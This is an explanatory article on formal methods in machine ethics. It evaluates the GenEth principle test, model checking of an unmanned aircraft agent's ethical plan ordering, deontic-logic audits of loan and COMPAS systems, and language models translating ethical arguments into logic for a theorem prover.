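| All five | 123 of 140 | 88% |
| The four outsiders | 95 of 112 | 85% |

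The ethicists disagreed most about patients who refuse treatment, the dilemma for which Anderson and Anderson built MedEthEx. The Andersons think an autonomous system is unlikely to work in such a sensitive domain anyway. They find the clearer agreement in the other three domains encouraging.

They also report that a majority of the five ethicists agreed with the system on each of the 28 questions. All five agreed on 17 questions, and the other 11 drew 17 dissenting answers in total. Since no question could have had more than two dissenters, six must have had two and five must have had one. The project's ethicist never dissented, so the four outside ethicists split evenly on those six questions, and a majority of them agreed with the system on only 22.

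Anderson and Anderson don't report how often the ethicists agreed with one another, but we can calculate this from these counts. If each question had two possible answers, two outside ethicists gave the same answer 77% of the time on average. The system matched an outside ethicist 85% of the time, so it predicted their answers better than another of the ethicists would have. This comparison is the test's best evidence for GenEth, and the ethicists' disagreement shows that 100% would be an unreasonable target.

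Including training cases in the test weakens the result. GenEth always reproduces the verdicts it learned from, so an outsider's agreement on a training case supports the original verdict but doesn't show that the principle works on new cases. Only 44 of the 140 answers came from outsiders on new questions, and Anderson and Anderson give no separate total for them. A stronger test would use only new cases, written by people who had never seen the principle.

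It would also compare the principle with simpler rules. On the driving cases, a weighted sum does just as well if respect for autonomy counts half as much as each of the other duties:

```
p(a1, a2) ← 2Δcollision + 2Δlane + Δautonomy + 2Δspeed + 2Δharm > 0
```

The sums for the six positive cases are 2, 2, 2, 8, 6 and 2, so this rule is complete and consistent for them. If the difference on speed is 2, the rule also takes control from the driver who is slightly over the limit, as GenEth's principle does. Unlike GenEth's five clauses, it can never rank each of two actions above the other. At least for driving, the test gives no reason to prefer the clauses to the sum.

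Anderson and Anderson expect that agreement would rise if they reworded the questions to make the ethical features clearer. Rewording could clear up misunderstandings, but it could also direct the ethicists' attention to the features GenEth already uses, making the test less likely to reveal a feature that GenEth lacks.

### Proving that an agent follows its ordering

Verification means checking whether a system meets its requirements, and formal verification does this with a mathematical proof. *Towards Moral Autonomous Systems* (2017) calls model checking the most popular method. A model checker explores every state that a program, or a simplified model of it, can reach and checks whether any violates a stated property.

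In *Ethical Choice in Unforeseen Circumstances*, Dennis, Fisher and colleagues applied model checking to the software agent that makes high-level decisions for an unmanned aircraft. The agent has beliefs, goals and a library of plans. Its ordinary plans obey the Rules of the Air, which pilots must follow. If those plans run out or fail, the agent requests new ones from a planner, which labels each with the ethical concerns it might violate.

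An ethical policy ranks each concern, with higher ranks for concerns that are more serious to violate. To compare two plans, the agent in effect counts the concerns each plan violates at the highest rank, then moves down a rank if the counts are equal. The plan with fewer violations at the first rank where the counts differ is more ethical. This is a strict priority order in which each duty score is minus the number of violations at that rank. Every plan has a fixed place in the order, so cycles are impossible. The agent ignores how badly a plan violates a concern.

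In one scenario, the aircraft's brakes fail as it lines up for take-off:

| Route | What it might hit or damage | Ranks |
|---|---|---|
| Turn left | The aircraft itself, runway lights | 1, 2 |
| Turn right | The aircraft itself, an airport worker | 1, 3 |
| Continue straight on | A manned aircraft crossing the runway | 4 |

The agent turns left, because the other routes each risk something of a higher rank.

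For the proof, Dennis and colleagues used a scenario in which another aircraft approaches head-on. The Rules of the Air require a right turn, but the intruder keeps coming. The planner then offers three plans:

- Turning left breaks the turn-right rule (rank 2).
- Returning to base risks hitting another aircraft (rank 4).
- An emergency landing also risks hitting another aircraft (rank 4), and in addition risks hitting objects on the ground (rank 3) and breaks the rule about flying below 500 feet (rank 2).

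The model checker let the intruder appear or disappear at any point, so it covered every order in which the plans could succeed or fail. Dennis and colleagues checked one property for each of the four concerns. For objects on the ground, it was:

```
□( B concern(ground) → B others_violate([ground, aircraft]) )
```

The symbol □ means "always", and B means "the agent believes that". Whenever the agent's chosen plan risks hitting something on the ground, every plan it has not yet tried must risk hitting either something on the ground or another aircraft. The checker explored 54 states and took 21 to 25 seconds for each property.

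The four properties don't guarantee that the agent picks the most ethical plan. Suppose it has tried turning left and then chooses the emergency landing over returning to base. Both plans carry the same risk of hitting an aircraft, so all four properties still hold, but the landing is worse because it adds two violations. The properties therefore need checking as carefully as the program. Dennis and colleagues note that further properties of this kind could establish that the agent always picks the most ethical plan.

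A complete proof would still depend on the ranks. The paper's code for the brake failure reverses the ranks given in the text, probably by mistake. It gives rank 4 to damaging the unmanned aircraft and rank 1 to hitting the manned one. An agent running that code would drive straight at the manned aircraft, and a model checker could correctly prove that the agent had chosen the best plan under its policy.

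The proof also depends on the planner's labels, which the researchers wrote by hand for each scenario. If the planner overlooks the airport worker, the agent may turn right. *Formal verification of ethical choices in autonomous systems* (Dennis, Fisher and colleagues, 2016) therefore proves only that the agent picks the most ethical available plan "to the best of its beliefs".

Dennis and others have also applied verification to different kinds of agent. *Towards Verifiably Ethical Robot Behaviour* (Dennis, Fisher and Winfield, 2015) verifies a "governor" that predicts the outcomes of a robot's options and removes the less ethical ones. *Formal Analysis of Deontic Logic Model for Ethical Decisions* (Ghosh and Smith, 2025) presents a way to build a model of a system automatically from its obligatory, permissible and forbidden actions and then query it with a model checker. *Formal Ethical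 Obligations in Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Shea-Blymyer and Abbas, 2024) presents one algorithm that checks whether a trained agent has the right obligations and another that changes its behaviour to meet them. The paper illustrates both on simple grid worlds and on models that approximate neural networks.

*Towards Moral Autonomous Systems* warns that verifying a complete complex system is probably unrealistic, and that systems which learn new ethical principles are especially hard to verify. GenEth's principles avoid part of this difficulty because each one is a fixed formula once training stops, so a model checker could verify it in the same way as the aircraft's policy. If the machine kept learning, it would need a new proof after every change.

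### Duties that unfold over time

Many duties concern the order of events. A bank may have to let people appeal after it rejects them, for example. Priya and Rao (2025), in *Deontic Temporal Logic for Formal Verification of AI Ethics*, add operators for time to standard deontic logic so that formulas can express such duties. With ◇ for "eventually", the bank's duty is:

```
□( ¬approved → ◇P appeal )
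```

Priya and Rao wrote five requirements for a loan approval system and five for COMPAS, a program that US courts use to predict whether defendants will reoffend. They used a solver called Z3 to check example datasets against these requirements. They report that the loan system failed two requirements and COMPAS failed three, and conclude that neither system is ethical.

Several of the formulas don't mean what Priya and Rao intended. They write the ban on basing loan decisions on gender as follows:

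```
¬P( woman → approved )
```

In standard deontic logic, "not permitted" means that the opposite is obligatory. The opposite of "if the applicant is a woman, the bank approves the loan" is that the applicant is a woman and the bank rejects her. A table of the four possible cases makes this clear:

| Applicant | Decision | Is "woman → approved" true? | Does the case meet the requirement? |
|---|---|---|---|
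| Woman | Approved | Yes | No |
| Woman | Rejected | No | Yes |
| Man | Approved | Yes | No |
| Man | Rejected | Yes | No |

Taken literally, the formula requires every applicant to be a woman whom the bank rejects, so any bank that has ever served a man violates it, however fair the bank is. The corresponding formula for COMPAS requires every defendant to be African-American and to have a low risk score.

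Some requirements are also too easy to meet. The duty to give every applicant a decision becomes O(approved ∨ ¬approved), which a bank would satisfy even if it never answered an application. To test the right to appeal, the loan program counts every rejected applicant as able to appeal, so the system passes without any evidence that an appeals process exists.

The link between formulas and data causes another error. For COMPAS, the statement "the system assesses this person" counts as true if the person went on to reoffend. The duty to assess people without using race therefore becomes a duty for everyone who isn't African-American to have reoffended. The printed algorithm also doesn't define permission or obligation for the solver, so a reader can't reconstruct how each result came about.

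The requirement that applicants with similar finances get the same decision is much closer to what it should express, and the loan system fails it. Priya and Rao attribute this to a gender disparity. But the formula doesn't mention gender, and any bank with a minimum credit score would fail if two applicants fell just on either side of it. To test for gender bias, a formula could compare men and women with the same finances:

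```
same_finances(i, j) ∧ different_gender(i, j) → (approved(i) ↔ approved(j))
```

The symbol ↔ means that both sides are true or both are false. This formula tests for unequal treatment and doesn't require knowledge of how the system reached its decisions. Priya and Rao acknowledge that they check only recorded decisions and that their results are not findings about systems in actual use.

*A Computational Ethical Framework for Financial Digital Phenotyping for Mental Health* (2026) applies the same kind of logic to a study that uses people's financial data. It turns requirements from an ethics review, a data protection assessment, earlier research and the EU AI Act into constraints that software can check. Written sources like these help with the translation problem because an auditor can compare each formula with the passage it came from.

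### Formal Raising

*Formal Raising* (Drechsler and Plump, October 2026) proposes using formal properties throughout a language model's development. It builds on "model raising", the idea that a model should acquire values from the start of training instead of after it has gained its abilities. Developers would also write some of these values as properties that a program can check.

So far, they have built a short C program that compares actions. Each property has a priority and a function that checks whether an action violates the property. The program compares the number of violations at each priority, starting from the highest, much as the unmanned aircraft does. In one example, an attacker asks where someone is. Telling the truth endangers a life (priority 100), while lying violates truthfulness (priority 50), so the program ranks lying above telling the truth. It needs no written exception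 for lies that save lives, and it still records the lie as a violation.

If two actions violate the same number of properties at each priority, the program reports that it can't decide. This improves on MedEthEx's principle, which doesn't distinguish a tie from a case it fails to cover.

A designer can also mark a property as "hard". The program then rejects any action that violates a hard property if another action violates none. In the paper's example, non-discrimination is hard, and the program rejects a discriminatory action that would have avoided a minor inconvenience. But the code checks hard properties before priorities, so it would reject the same action even if it would have saved a life, although protection of life has the highest priority in the table. Drechsler and Plump present their ordering only as an illustration, but a designer who tested the program on their example alone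 would miss this consequence.

The rest of the proposal is still a plan. Drechsler and Plump suggest that the program's verdicts could supply training examples, filter a model's actions or identify cases that need a human teacher, but they report no experiment in which they trained a model this way. They also want properties about sequences of events, such as requiring the system to get authorisation before a dangerous action.

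They state that any guarantee would cover only the chosen properties and would depend on the program's information about the world. The C program receives facts such as "this action violates autonomy" as inputs. If another component wrongly classifies a manipulative message as harmless, the program will reason correctly from a false premise.

### Language models that write the formulas

Translating ethical arguments into logic by hand is slow, so some researchers use language models to translate them and a theorem prover to check the result. Farjami and colleagues tested this in January 2026 on 103 short arguments, 47 of them about ethics, mostly medical ethics. Among these 47 arguments, 12 derive a reason from a principle, 3 involve a reason that loses its force, 19 involve conflicts between reasons and 13 concern euthanasia. The other 56 test skills such as everyday reasoning and relating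 obligation to permission.

Each argument has premises, a verdict and an explanation that connects them. The procedure has four steps:

1. A language model translates the argument into formulas.
2. Software checks that the formulas are well formed and that the premises don't contradict one another.
3. The theorem prover Isabelle tries to derive the verdict.
4. If the proof fails, the model sees which step failed and revises the explanation, up to three times.

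Farjami and colleagues compared four logics. First-order logic has no operator for obligation, so the model has to add rules such as "whatever is obligatory is permitted". KD is standard deontic logic. System E is Åqvist's logic of conditional obligation. The fourth logic, by José Carmo and Andrew Jones, also has conditional obligations but separates what ought ideally to happen from what ought to happen in the actual circumstances. The models were GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V1, both now well behind the best. The table shows how often each combination ended in a valid proof:

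| Logic | All 103, GPT-4o | All 103, DeepSeek | 47 ethics cases, GPT-4o | 47 ethics cases, DeepSeek |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First-order | 40% | 43% | 13% | 15% |
| KD | 78% | 77% | 77% | 68% |
| System E | 51% | 60% | 38% | 53% |
| Carmo and Jones | 75% | 61% | 83% | 66% |

First-order logic did much worse than the other logics on ethics, which suggests that a built-in "ought" helps. But it did best on the ten everyday reasoning cases, with 80% for GPT-4o and 90% for DeepSeek. The differences among the leading results are less certain, since GPT-4o's 83% with Carmo and Jones's logic is 39 cases out of 47, only three more than with KD. More expressive logics were also harder to write correctly. DeepSeek made syntax errors in 19% of cases with Carmo and Jones's logic, while GPT-4o made them in only 2% with KD.

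KD's success is surprising, because it can't represent two conflicting obligations without contradiction. One of the study's cases shows how the models got around this. A patient refuses a simple, life-saving treatment while severely confused by a high fever, and the verdict is that he ought to receive it. In KD, the model used a single symbol for the whole statement that the refusal is a reason not to treat him, instead of writing the refusal as an obligation. This avoids the contradiction, but the symbol has no logical connection to what anyone ought to do, so the model has to add a sentence to restore that connection.

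Only Carmo and Jones's logic led to a valid proof in this case. The model wrote both reasons as conditional obligations. After the first attempt failed, it added that the duty to promote wellbeing takes precedence when a refusal isn't autonomous.

The added sentence is a moral principle, and most of the argument depends on it. It is plausible here, but a model could prove the opposite verdict by adding instead that a refusal always takes precedence. The success rates therefore measure how often a model can find premises that lead to a given verdict, not whether those premises are true. Farjami and colleagues say they make no claim about which verdicts are right. Reversing each verdict and counting how often the models still produce a proof would be a useful control, but the study doesn't report one.

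### Proofs of the wrong formula

A prover checks whether the conclusion follows from the formulas, but it can't check whether the formulas correctly translate the English sentences. If a principle is mistranslated, a proof can be valid and still not apply to the original principle.

For KD, Farjami and colleagues told the models to ignore tense unless it expresses an obligation or permission, and to reuse a symbol when two sentences concern the same action. Meaning can easily get lost this way, because "the patient agreed to surgery" and "the patient agrees to surgery" can become the same formula. A rule that permits surgery on anyone who agrees would also cover someone who agreed last week and has since changed his mind. The consistency check would catch the error only if another premise stated that he no longer agrees.

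Consistency checks miss other mistranslations. Priya and Rao's formula about gender is consistent, since a bank could have only female applicants and reject them all. Drechsler and Plump suggest that language models could draft properties from policy documents, software could check them for consistency and redundancy, and human experts could approve them. The experts would have to catch a formula like Priya and Rao's by reading it, which is difficult when the English label beside it describes the intended rule.

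Trying the formula on simple cases is more reliable than reading it. Readers don't need to know deontic logic to understand the four-row table for the loan rule, and anyone who saw that approving a woman for a loan breaks the rule would know something had gone wrong. Software could produce such tables, and an ethicist could mark the surprising rows.

Two people or language models could also translate the same rule independently and use a prover to check whether their formulas are equivalent. If they aren't, a model finder such as Nitpick can often produce a situation in which one formula holds and the other doesn't, and the ethicist can decide which is right. This comparison will not reveal a mistake that both translators make, which is a particular risk if both are copies of the same language model.
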